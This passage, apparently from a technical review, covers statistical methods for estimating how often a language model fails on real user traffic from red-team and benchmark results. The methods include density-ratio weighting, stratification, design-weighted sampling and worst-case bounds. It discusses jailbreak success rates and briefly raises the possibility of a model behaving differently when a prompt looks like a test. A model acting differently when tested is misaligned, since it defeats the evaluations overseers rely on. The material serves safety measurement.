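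A threshold τ divides the pairs that a candidate would produce into two regions. The overlap region contains those with c(0 | z) of at least τ, for which the logs hold comparable data. The rest form the cold-start region. For the click predictor, the paper proves that with high probability

error in candidate j's click rate ≤ prediction error in the overlap region + μ_j(τ) + sampling error

where μ_j(τ) is the share of the candidate's pairs in the cold-start region. In the overlap region the true ratio cannot exceed 1/τ, so the prediction error there is at most 1/τ times the corresponding error on logged data. In the cold-start region the proof assumes the worst, that every prediction could be completely wrong. Lowering τ shrinks the cold-start region but loosens the limit on errors in the overlap region. The threshold doesn't remove any pairs from the estimate. Instead it leads to a decision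 rule for large samples, which accepts the offline choice of policy if twice the largest cold-start share is within the loss the company will tolerate and otherwise sends the candidates to a live trial. More logs from the same policy reduce the other two terms but not the cold-start share.

The simulation had 10,000 users and 1,000 ads, with 70,000 logged impressions in each of 350 trials. In the production test, the current policy and five candidates each served part of Meta's live traffic, so the authors could compare the predictions with observed click rates. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true click rate. The production column averages only the five candidates, because the methods that use weights directly have no error on the current policy by construction.

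| Method | Simulation, low overlap | Simulation, medium overlap | Simulation, high overlap | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted clicks alone | 7.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Click predictor, unweighted training | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Click predictor, weighted training | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Doubly robust, unweighted training | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Doubly robust, weighted training | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

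Weighted training helped most where overlap was low, and slightly increased the click predictor's average error where overlap was high. On live traffic, the doubly robust correction mattered much more than weighted training. None of the methods simply predicted the current policy's click rate for every candidate. That might also have done well if the policies had similar click rates, so the production errors don't show how much the weights helped.

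Picking the best candidate was harder. On production data, the weighted click predictor chose correctly in 40% of random subsamples and the weighted doubly robust method in 44%, compared with 36% for the unweighted click predictor and 20% for a random guess. The candidates were nearly tied, and the order of the top two reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should go to a live trial.

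The authors also removed the step that calibrates the classifier, and the simulation results barely changed. The step had almost nothing to correct, since the classifier's loss on new data was 1.71 with or without it. The result therefore doesn't show that calibration is unimportant.

### What carries over to prompts

The weighting identity applies to prompts unchanged. So does the doubly robust method, at least on paper. The tester would train a predictor f̂(x) of the chance of failure, apply it to m logged prompts x′_j, and correct it with the n red-team results:

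(1/m) Σ f̂(x′_j) + (1/n) Σ w_i (y_i − f̂(x_i))

With full overlap, this estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the predictor is correct. In the running example, however, the second sum can't correct the predictions for ordinary use. Suppose two predictors both match the observed failure rate in each of the three red-team groups, so the correction is zero for both. If one gives ordinary prompts the same 0.5% chance of failure as borderline requests, its estimate is 503 failures per 100,000. If the other gives them a zero chance, its estimate is 8.2 per 100,000.

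Dividing prompts into overlap and cold-start regions helps measure how much traffic the red-team prompts miss. Ordinary use makes up 98.98% of traffic and has no red-team counterpart, so it falls in the cold-start region at any threshold. Under the worst-case assumption, the upper limit on its contribution to the failure rate would be almost 99%, which is too high to be useful. The limit was loose for ads too. Even in the high-overlap simulations, the average cold-start share was about 12%, so the rule guaranteed only that the chosen policy's click rate was within about 0.24 of the best, while the worst method's average loss was 0.0028.

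The advertising problem was much easier in other respects. All the policies served the same users, and only the choice of ad differed. The simulation's classifier correctly identified which of up to six candidates had produced a pair 32% of the time, not far above chance, so the distributions were close. Red-team prompts and user prompts, by contrast, have different authors with different aims. Clicks are also far more common than failures. The simulation set the average chance of a click on a randomly chosen ad at 15%, so 20,000 impressions would bring about 3,000 clicks, while the borderline estimate in the running example depends on five failures. Meta could also settle doubtful cases with a live trial, but doing that for a harmful failure would expose users to it.

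A language model developer with access to logged prompts can run the new model on them and grade the responses, whereas an advertiser can't learn from old logs whether a user would have clicked on an ad that never appeared. Grading the responses gives an estimate for production traffic without weighting, so weighting is useful mainly for rare failures, or when the tester may use logs to fit a classifier but not to generate new responses.

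A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that reweights a red-team set with a classifier and checks the result against the actual failure rate in production. The search did not cover company websites or news reports. The advertising study made this kind of check, but for clicks rather than language model failures.

### Why an accurate classifier is a bad sign

High accuracy is a bad sign here because it means that the two sources have little in common. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* therefore uses the classifier's AUC as a warning sign alongside the effective sample size. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example from one source above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

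In the running example, a classifier with exactly the right probabilities would identify the source of 99.1% of the pooled prompts. It would make nearly all its mistakes on borderline requests, where it could only guess. Those requests also account for 61% of the corrected failure rate. Suppose the red team's prompts all have some giveaway, such as a vendor's formatting or unusually careful spelling. The classifier can then separate the borderline requests by source too, and its accuracy rises to 100%. Every red-team prompt then has d = 0 and a weight of zero, so the corrected failure rate is also zero.

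In practice, the fitted weights would be small but arbitrary. When logistic regression can separate the two sources perfectly, it can always reduce its loss further by making its coefficients larger. Only the penalty on large coefficients, or the point at which training stops, keeps d above zero, so the corrected failure rate depends on how strong the penalty is or when training stops.

Prompt collections do contain such giveaways. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public collections of attacks and harmless text, totaling about 105,000 samples. A simple classifier that used features of a language model's internal activations identified which collection a sample came from 96.6% of the time. Some of the collections were very different kinds of text, such as company emails and attacks hidden in the output of software tools, so a red-team set and real chat traffic may be harder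 to tell apart. The harmless collections were also not production traffic, so the result doesn't directly measure how much real traffic overlaps with any of the attacks.

A feature that reveals a prompt's source is safe to hide from the classifier if, among otherwise similar prompts, it doesn't affect the chance of failure. If it does, hiding it combines prompts that have different failure rates. Suppose the tester keeps only the topic of each prompt, and the jailbreaks cover the same topics as the borderline requests. The combined group contains 6,000 red-team prompts with 1,505 failures and makes up 1.01% of traffic. Every prompt in it gets a weight of 0.0168, which is 84 times the correct value for jailbreaks. The estimate rises from 8.2 to about 254 failures per 100,000 because the calculation now gives users' borderline requests a failure rate that comes mostly from jailbreaks.

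The same red-team results can therefore give zero, 8.2 or 254 failures per 100,000, depending on which features the classifier uses. The features have to include a jailbreak's wrapping, since that is why the model fails. A vendor's formatting seems safe to remove unless the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. To check this, a tester could rewrite a sample of red-team prompts in the style of ordinary users and measure whether the failure rate changes.

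Removing only the irrelevant features can be difficult. Fomin studied detectors of malicious prompts that performed worse on collections absent from their training data, and removed the 16 directions in the model's activations that best identified which collection a prompt came from. Accuracy on unseen collections fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one collection to a loss of 34 on another. Removing the identifying directions should have helped if they carried no other information. Fomin concludes that information about where a prompt came from partly overlaps with information about whether it is malicious. This is indirect evidence about failure rates, because the detectors predicted whether a prompt was an attack, not whether a model would comply with it.

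Missing features can also make the usual diagnostics look better. Malmir and colleagues hid the ads' features from their classifier in stages. The effective sample size rose from 59% of the actual sample with no features hidden to 100% with all of them hidden, because the classifier could no longer distinguish the policies and gave every pair the same weight. The error of the weighted-clicks method also rose, from 5.6% to 10.5%. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the classifier's features capture the differences that affect the outcome. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether they do, since it is low both when the sources are similar and when important features are missing.

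### Telescoping ratio estimation

When two sources are far apart, even a classifier with the right features and plenty of data can estimate the ratio badly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* calls this the density-chasm problem. Many different values of d can separate such sources almost perfectly, so good and bad estimates of the ratio give nearly the same loss. In the paper's simplest example, the estimate was far off even though the model had the correct form, only one adjustable parameter, and 10,000 samples from each source to learn from.

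The paper's solution is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. It constructs intermediate datasets, called waymarks, that change gradually from one source to the other. A separate classifier estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying these ratios gives the one the tester wants:

p_0/p_m = (p_0/p_1) · (p_1/p_2) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m)

Here p_0 would be traffic and p_m the red-team set. Every intermediate density appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. To make a waymark, the method draws one example from each source and either blends their vectors or takes some coordinates from one and the rest from the other. In the simple example, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. It also worked on 320-dimensional artificial data with a divergence of 80 nats, whereas single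 classifiers start to fail at around 20.

*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) takes the idea to its limit by changing one distribution smoothly into the other. It estimates how fast the log density changes along the way and adds up the changes.

In telescoping, each classifier trains only on two neighbouring waymarks, but the final product needs all of them to be accurate on the same prompt, which may resemble nothing that most of them trained on. The original paper mentions this weakness but reports no harm from it in its experiments. Srivastava and colleagues later showed that it can cause large errors. For two narrow bell curves with a true divergence of 200 nats, a single classifier estimated 22 and telescoping estimated 136. Their alternative, which trains one classifier to distinguish the two sources and all the intermediate datasets at once, estimated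 203.

An error of three nats matters even when the divergence is 200, because the divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio. An error of three in the logarithm changes the ratio by a factor of about 20, enough to turn 8 failures per 100,000 into 160. Srivastava and colleagues give no limit on the error of their method, and they note that its performance depends heavily on the choice of intermediate data, which must overlap with both sources. Neither paper tested its method on prompts, but user conversations that a safety filter has flagged might serve as intermediate data. Blending text is less promising, since joining half of a user's message to half of a jailbreak would often produce nonsense that a classifier could easily detect.

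Even a perfect ratio would not make the correction work when the sources are this far apart. If the divergence of traffic from the red-team set is 20 nats, a typical user prompt is about e²⁰, or 485 million, times more common in traffic than in the red-team set. A red team would have to write hundreds of millions of prompts to expect even one of that kind.

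## Weighting harm categories by their share of real conversations

Stratification needs no classifier probabilities. The tester sorts the red-team prompts and a sample of traffic into the same categories, called strata, measures the failure rate in each one, and multiplies it by that category's share of traffic. The three-group example did this with invented shares. In stratified sampling, the tester decides beforehand how many prompts each category gets. In post-stratification, the prompts already exist and the tester sorts them afterwards. The estimate has the same form either way:

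estimated failure rate = Σ π_k f̂_k

Here π_k is stratum k's share of traffic, and f̂_k is the share of its n_k red-team prompts on which the model failed. Every prompt in a stratum gets the same weight, so this is density-ratio weighting with the category as the only feature. The overlap and covariate-shift requirements therefore apply to each stratum.

If the shares come from a random sample of m logged inputs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

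Σ π_k² f_k(1 − f_k)/n_k + (1/m) [Σ π_k f_k² − (Σ π_k f_k)²]

The first part comes from having few red-team prompts, and the second from having few logged inputs. In the running example, the first part gives a standard error of 2.2 failures per 100,000, nearly all of it from borderline requests. With 100,000 logged inputs, the second part gives a standard error of about 1.0. Nearly all of that comes from jailbreaks, because an error in a group's share changes the estimate more when the model often fails on that group. The combined standard error is 2.4, on an estimate of 8.2.

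Allocating prompts to strata in proportion to π_k√(f_k(1 − f_k)) minimizes the first part. In the example, about 9,220 of the 10,000 prompts would then be borderline requests, 600 jailbreaks and 180 direct requests, and the standard error from this part would fall from 2.2 to 0.8. A red team looking for failures would be unlikely to choose this split, because the model handles borderline requests correctly 99.5% of the time.

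Strata can also help with grading. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines a small number of trusted labels with many from an automatic grader. It corrects for the grader's errors separately in each stratum, then takes a weighted sum of the stratum estimates. Because the grader may be more accurate on some kinds of input than on others, this gives tighter confidence intervals than a single correction for all inputs.

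### From refusal rates to expected failures

An appendix to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, applies this kind of weighting to published data. The failure rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, for which Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,694 risky requests and measured how often 22 models refused them. The requests cover 314 narrow categories taken from government regulations and company policies.

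The traffic shares come from a public collection of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, gave people free access to OpenAI's chat models in return for permission to publish what they wrote, and collected about a million conversations. They ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on each turn, and the review uses the share of turns it flagged in each category as that category's share of traffic. Its formula is

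calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of traffic

The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, one of the 20 models in the appendix.

| Category | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Share of turns | Expected failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
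| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |

Haiku's refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by about four percentage points, but its expected failures are 9.6 times as high for sexual content as for violence. Most of that gap comes from the traffic shares, since the classifier flagged sexual content 7.5 times as often as violence. Across the 20 models, the ratio of expected failures ranges from about 5 to 14.

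The review's calculation preserves the ranking of models within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier. It does not preserve the ranking for the total, although the review concludes that it does. Claude 3 Opus has the second-highest overall refusal rate, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has the seventh-highest. But when the four categories are added up, Llama ranks third, with about 1,370 expected failures per 100,000 turns, and Opus ranks fifth, with about 2,000, because Llama refuses more sexual requests. These totals are approximate because one turn can have several flags. The classifier's category shares add up to 7.61%, but it flagged only 6.05% of user turns. A proper stratified estimate would put each turn in exactly one stratum.

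The appendix gives no confidence intervals, which matters most for the small numbers. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every self-harm prompt, so its expected frequency of self-harm failures is zero. All the self-harm refusal rates in the appendix are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that there were about 90 prompts. Zero failures in 90 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.3%, or about 1.6 failures per 100,000 turns.

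The traffic shares are uncertain too. Zhao and colleagues also ran a second classifier, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of user turns. Both classifiers flagged only 3.73%, and manual checks found that most turns flagged by just one of them were toxic. Counting a turn if either classifier flagged it would raise the toxic share from 6.05% to 10.46%. The figure for sexual content is also unclear. In the category table it is 5.93% of turns, but in the text it is 88.51% of flagged user turns, which works out to 5.35% of all user turns.

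In a second illustration, the review uses a failure rate to estimate annual legal liability. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of jailbreaks that asked for copyrighted material. The review multiplies this rate by the share of traffic that is jailbreaks (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.65 million), and a typical award ($31,591). The product is about $13,800 a year, or about $10,000 if each factor is first rounded to a power or half-power of ten.

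The traffic share is again the weakest factor. The review acknowledges that no figure exists for jailbreaks seeking copyrighted material, so the 1% covers jailbreaks for any purpose. If only one jailbreak in 100 sought copyrighted material, the liability would be $138. The typical award is also a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, with the spread the review reports, their average is about 13 times higher.

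The review's third illustration concerns teenagers who discuss mental health with chatbots. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The review estimates 46,200 such interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference comes mainly from their assumed platform shares of 59% and 3%. After accounting for severity and how far the responses fell short, the review estimates that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The category shares come from a survey of how many teenagers have had each problem. They would match the shares of conversations only if teenagers brought up every problem with a chatbot equally often.

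### Prompt difficulty within a category

Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a traffic share assumes that the benchmark's prompts are, on average, as hard for the model as users' prompts in the same category. That assumption is doubtful for AIR-Bench. Language models wrote most of its prompts and were instructed to make the risky intention clear. Zeng and colleagues then reworded some in uncommon dialects or added appeals to authority to make them more effective against safety-trained models. They also counted evasive answers as non-refusals, so the review's failure rate includes responses that gave no harmful help.

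Other differences could make the benchmark easier than real use. An openly stated bad intention is easy to recognise, but users may be vague or reveal their purpose over several messages. Users also copy jailbreaks that already work. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts, most of them for sexual content, with success rates between 16% and 71%.

WildChat includes the chatbot's replies, so it allows a rough check on the result. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 70% of its conversations. For these versions, the review's method predicts failures in 3.3% and 3.8% of turns across the four categories, while the moderation classifier flagged 5.18% of all chatbot turns. The figures are fairly close, but they measure different things. The classifier flags sexual or violent text, which a permitted story may contain, while the benchmark's grader flags help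 with a risky request. These differences in grading could hide a difference in difficulty between the benchmark's prompts and real ones.

Failure rates vary within categories. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when it was about gender or occupation. The review cites work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" separated into groups such as operational planning and fictional role play.

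Suppose a model fails on 152 of a benchmark's 1,000 requests about violence, which is Haiku's rate of 15.2%. Half the requests are plain, and the other half use a disguise, such as a claim to be an expert. The counts and the users' mix below are invented.

| Type of request | Benchmark prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of users' violent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 90% |
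| Disguised | 500 | 142 | 28.4% | 10% |

The model's failure rate on users' violence prompts is 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 28.4% = 4.64%. Violence makes up 0.79% of traffic, so the model fails on these prompts about 37 times per 100,000 turns, not 120. Treating plain and disguised requests as separate strata corrects the error completely if, within each type, the model fails as often on users' prompts as on benchmark prompts.

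The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 10 failures among plain requests. The standard error rises from 7.5% of the estimate to 12.9%. Getting back to 7.5% would take about 3,000 prompts split equally, or about 2,400 if three quarters of them were plain. The tester also has to sort the logged messages by type to estimate the 90:10 split, and uncertainty about that split adds error.

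Dividing categories further makes these problems worse. AIR-Bench averages only 18 prompts for each of its 314 categories, and a model that refuses all 18 could still have a failure rate of 15%. A tester relying on published traffic shares may not get shares for categories this fine, since privacy rules can lead a developer to withhold small counts.

The best divisions separate prompts with different failure rates, whatever their topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had this problem when it rewrote test questions in different writing styles. Rewrites of hard questions failed its checks more often, which could leave too many easy questions in the new set. The study therefore grouped the questions by the average score of all the models it tested and weighted each group by its share of the original set. A red-team tester could likewise group prompts by how often several older models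 fail on them. The same models would have to answer the logged prompts too, and a tester with permission for that could usually run the new model on them directly. The method is more useful if the logs already contain graded responses from older models. (OpenAI instead fitted a regression from failure rates on difficult prompts to rates in production.)

The review's stated aim is to show a qualitative pattern, not to estimate risk precisely, and that pattern can hold even if benchmark prompts and users' requests differ greatly in difficulty. Haiku failed on 19.4% of the benchmark's sexual-content prompts. If its failure rate on violence stayed the same, its rate on users' sexual requests would have to be about 2% for sexual content to produce as few failures as violence. The absolute numbers are much less reliable, because the invented mix of plain and disguised requests alone changed one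 of them by a factor of three.

### Measuring the share of a rare category

In the running example, jailbreaks make up 0.01% of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 logged inputs would contain one jailbreak on average, but about 37% of such samples would contain none. With none in the sample, the estimated share is zero, so the corrected failure rate omits jailbreak failures and falls from 8.2 to 5.2 per 100,000.

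A careful tester would also calculate the largest share that is consistent with finding none. The 95% upper bound is the value of π that solves

(1 − π)^10,000 = 0.05

The solution is 0.03%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If jailbreaks made up that share of inputs, they would contribute 9.0 failures per 100,000 instead of 3.0, raising the total to 14.2. Estimating the share to within about 20% would require about 96 jailbreaks, which would take about 960,000 inputs to find.

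Testers can search for rare inputs with an automatic detector, but the number of detections isn't the number of jailbreaks. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which studies how to label expressions of grievance in text, distinguishes what different samples can measure. Sentences with a high keyword score show how often the detector's detections are correct, while those with a very low score show how much it misses. Only a uniform random sample, or a stratified sample reweighted to a stated population, can support a claim about how common grievances are.

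Suppose a log of one million inputs contains 100 jailbreaks. A detector flags 1,000 inputs, including 80 of the jailbreaks. Graders have time to check 10,000 inputs, so they check everything flagged and a random 9,000 of the remaining 999,000. Any jailbreak among those 9,000 stands for 111 inputs, because each unflagged input had a 1 in 111 chance of selection. This multiplier, the inverse of the selection probability, is called a design weight.

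The graders now find at least 80 jailbreaks instead of about one, but the standard error falls only by about half, from about 100% of the true share to 47%. A random sample about 4.5 times as large would give the same improvement. All the remaining error comes from the 20 missed jailbreaks. About 84% of the time, the sample of 9,000 would include none of them, and the tester would estimate 80 jailbreaks per million. The upper bound would still be about 410 per million, because finding none in 9,000 cannot rule out a few hundred among the unflagged inputs.

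Grading errors also become more serious. If a grader mistakes one harmless unflagged input for a jailbreak, the estimate rises by 111 per million, which is more than the true total.

### Oversampling suspected violations at Pinterest

Pinterest uses design weights to estimate the percentage of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Because the measure is a share of views, an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year.

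Each item j has C_j views and a risk score s_j from Pinterest's existing safety models. The system draws items with probability p_j proportional to

C_j^ν · (s_j^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours widely viewed and risky items. With both at zero, every item has the same chance of being drawn. With both at 1, the chance is roughly proportional to views times risk. The small positive constant ε keeps it possible to draw an item with a risk score near zero. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they aren't left out.

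A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules, giving Y_i = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk score plays no part in this decision. The estimate is

Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

Dividing by p_i removes the effect of oversampling. If one item was ten times as likely to be drawn as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much. The estimator is self-normalised. Self-normalisation gave a badly wrong answer for the red-team set because that set contained no ordinary use. Here every viewed item can be sampled, so the denominator estimates all views, not just those of suspicious items.

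In production, favouring risky items raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. As in the jailbreak example, precision doesn't necessarily improve by the same factor. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and found that risk-based sampling gave narrower confidence intervals and negligible bias. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the accuracy of the production estimates.

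For these policy areas, 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day were enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. The smallest of these samples would have to contain roughly 800 violations a day, according to the paper's planning formula. Jailbreaks or harmful responses from a language model may be far too rare to appear that often in a sample of that size.

Labelling mistakes can be corrected in principle. If the labeller finds a share r of true violations and wrongly flags a share a of acceptable content, the true rate is

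(measured rate − a) / (r − a)

Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, r is 90%, and a is 0.01%. The measured rate is 0.019%, and the formula recovers 0.01%. But if the tester believes a is 0.02%, the corrected rate is negative. Checking an error rate this small takes tens of thousands of acceptable items with trusted labels. Dobi and colleagues present the correction as optional and instead monitor the labeller's error rates over time.

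### Known probabilities and estimated ratios

Pinterest chooses the selection probabilities, so it knows them when it calculates the weights. A poor risk score widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. If the score mistakenly triples an item's chance of selection, the item's design weight falls to a third, which cancels the error. Pinterest can check this when it updates the risk model by comparing estimates that use the old scores, the new scores or no scores. These should agree within their sampling error.

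With a red-team set, a mistake in the classifier makes the weights wrong, as in the earlier example of miscalibrated jailbreak probabilities. Nothing cancels the error, and a confidence interval that treats the weights as correct doesn't account for it. The tester can't look up the true selection probabilities, because nobody sampled the prompts from traffic by a rule.

A developer could use Pinterest's design on its own logs by sampling user prompts according to a risk score, generating the new model's responses, grading them and applying the design weights. This would be the skewed sample that Williams and colleagues proposed, and it needs no red-team prompts. If the developer may read and label logged prompts but not run a new model on them, it can still use the design to measure how common jailbreaks are and take the failure rate from the red-team set. It then doesn't have to guess the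 traffic shares, but users' jailbreaks may still succeed more or less often than the red team's.

Known probabilities can also help with rare failures within a stratum, because the probability of each piece of text a language model generates can be calculated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples answers from the altered version, and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities are exact, and mixing in some of the original model's predictions ensures that any answer it could give remains possible. On tests of misuse and misalignment, the method matched the estimates from ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to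 estimate a harmful-output probability near 1 in 10,000. Such failures are easy to miss with one answer per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The method can therefore measure f(x) precisely for each prompt in a stratum, but it can't correct the mix of prompts. A language model can also calculate a probability for a user's prompt, but that probability measures how predictable the wording is to the model, not how likely users are to send it.

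## Attack benchmarks and ordinary chat traffic: where the two do not overlap

Weighting, classifiers and stratification can estimate the failure rate on production traffic from red-team results only where the red-team set contains similar prompts. In July 2026, Kaur examined how similar two widely used attack benchmarks are to ordinary chat. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company.

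The benchmarks were AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400, both made up mainly of requests that a safe model should refuse. For ordinary chat, Kaur drew 9,089 user queries at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, using only opening messages and removing duplicates. Kaur then used two methods to turn every prompt into numbers. TF-IDF records the word pairs in a prompt and gives rare ones more weight, while a neural network produces a 384-number embedding.

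The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by word pairs and 0.19 by embeddings. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two sources therefore differ, since these averages would be roughly equal if both sets came from the same distribution.

The averages don't show how much of the traffic has a counterpart in the benchmarks. Suppose that 1% of user queries were just like benchmark prompts and the other 99% had a similarity of 0.055 to them. The overall average would then be about 0.056, almost the same. But the running example has an overlap of only about 1%, and its whole estimate of 8.2 failures per 100,000 inputs comes from that part.

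Kaur also doesn't report how similar user queries are to one another. People ask chatbots about so many subjects that two random queries might be no more alike than a query and a benchmark prompt. Measures of distance between whole collections ranged from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the user queries, and from 0.014 to 0.022 between AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover only a narrow region of possible attacks. But if AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as from ordinary chat, its distance from ordinary chat is less remarkable.

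Kaur stresses that the sample represents ordinary use, but real traffic also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark could be far from ordinary chat and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The LMSYS sample could hardly fill this gap because, at the running example's rate, it would contain about one jailbreak. Removing duplicates also hides how often people reuse attacks. Some popular jailbreaks appear thousands of times in WildChat.

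### Unused prompts and uncovered traffic

A red-team set may include prompts that users never send and miss prompts that they do send. These two mismatches affect the estimate very differently.

A prompt that users never send has a traffic probability of zero, so its weight is zero and failures on it don't count toward the estimate. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 jailbreaks in the running example end in strings of nonsense characters found by an optimization program. No user sends these, and the model fails on 900 of them. The other 4,000 jailbreaks produce the remaining 600 failures, a rate of 15%. If users' jailbreaks all resemble those 4,000, users' jailbreaks contribute 1.5 failures per 100,000 inputs instead of 3.0, and the total falls from 8.2 to 6.7. The estimate then excludes 57% of the failures the red team found, which is correct as long as users don't send such prompts.

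Uncovered traffic is a more serious problem because its failure rate is unidentified. Even unlimited red-team data would be consistent with many different values. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from thin overlap, where the source data include every kind of input but some only very rarely. The paper surveys fields from climate science to language models in which researchers use sequences from one process to answer questions about another.

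More data or clipped weights can help when overlap is thin, but neither can identify the failure rate for inputs that are missing altogether. Treating rare inputs as missing is also a mistake, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the tester throws away usable data and reports a wider range than necessary. A classifier that separates the two sources almost perfectly indicates poor overlap, but it doesn't show whether the inputs are rare or missing.

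A finite log can't prove that users never send a prompt. If a prompt makes up one in ten million inputs, a service that handles a billion inputs a day receives it about 100 times a day, yet about 90% of logs with a million inputs will not contain it. A log of that size is only about 1.1 times as likely to lack the prompt if users never send it as if they send it at that rate. When the prompt is absent, the 95% upper bound on its share is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which here is three in a million, or 30 times the share in this example. The tester would need about 30 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the prompt at least once. A longer log lowers the upper bound but never brings it to zero.

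A single prompt this rare can add at most 0.01 failures per 100,000 inputs. A thousand such prompts could add 10 if the model always failed on them, more than the total of 8.2 in the running example. About 905 of the thousand would be missing from a log of a million inputs, but the whole group would appear about 100 times. This is a good reason to estimate traffic shares for groups of similar prompts, although the tester must then assume that the group's failure rate is the same in both sources.

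### What a tester can still report

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, address a similar problem in predicting how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. They split the quantity they want to estimate into a part the data cover and a part the data don't, much as the running example separates its three groups from ordinary use. For the covered part, the tester can report the 8.2 failures per 100,000 inputs and the 1.02% of traffic they come from.

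For the uncovered part of traffic, the tester knows only that each input's chance of failure is between 0% and 100%. Using those extremes gives worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds. In the example, the overall failure rate is between 8.2 per 100,000 and 98.99%. The width of this range equals the uncovered share of traffic, so writing more jailbreaks doesn't narrow it. The red-team set would have to cover 99.992% of traffic to reduce the width to 8.2 per 100,000. The lower bound still rules out a claim that the model fails only once in 100,000 inputs, apart from sampling error and any difference between users' prompts and red-team prompts in the same group.

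Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the outcome changes smoothly. For prompts, the assumption is that the chance of failure can't change by more than L times the distance between two prompts:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The tester chooses how to measure the distance d, and a smaller L is a stronger assumption. If a covered prompt x_j has an estimated failure rate of f̂(x_j), the failure rate of an uncovered prompt x must lie between f̂(x_j) − L·d(x, x_j) and f̂(x_j) + L·d(x, x_j). For each uncovered prompt, the tester keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, restricts both to between 0% and 100%, and then averages each limit over the uncovered traffic. Uncovered prompts can't tighten one another's limits, because going through another uncovered prompt never shortens the distance to a covered one. The calculation therefore only has to compare pairs of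 prompts, which makes it practical for large collections.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on clicks from Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown news articles at random. Users on one side of a cut-off in a single user feature could see every article, and the rest saw only the more promising half. The researchers kept only the visits that fitted one cut-off and used them to estimate click rates for lower ones, which would have shown the less promising articles to more users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap. With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ranges. Ranges with larger values of L consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the original random data, while a model that simply extrapolated predicted too many clicks.

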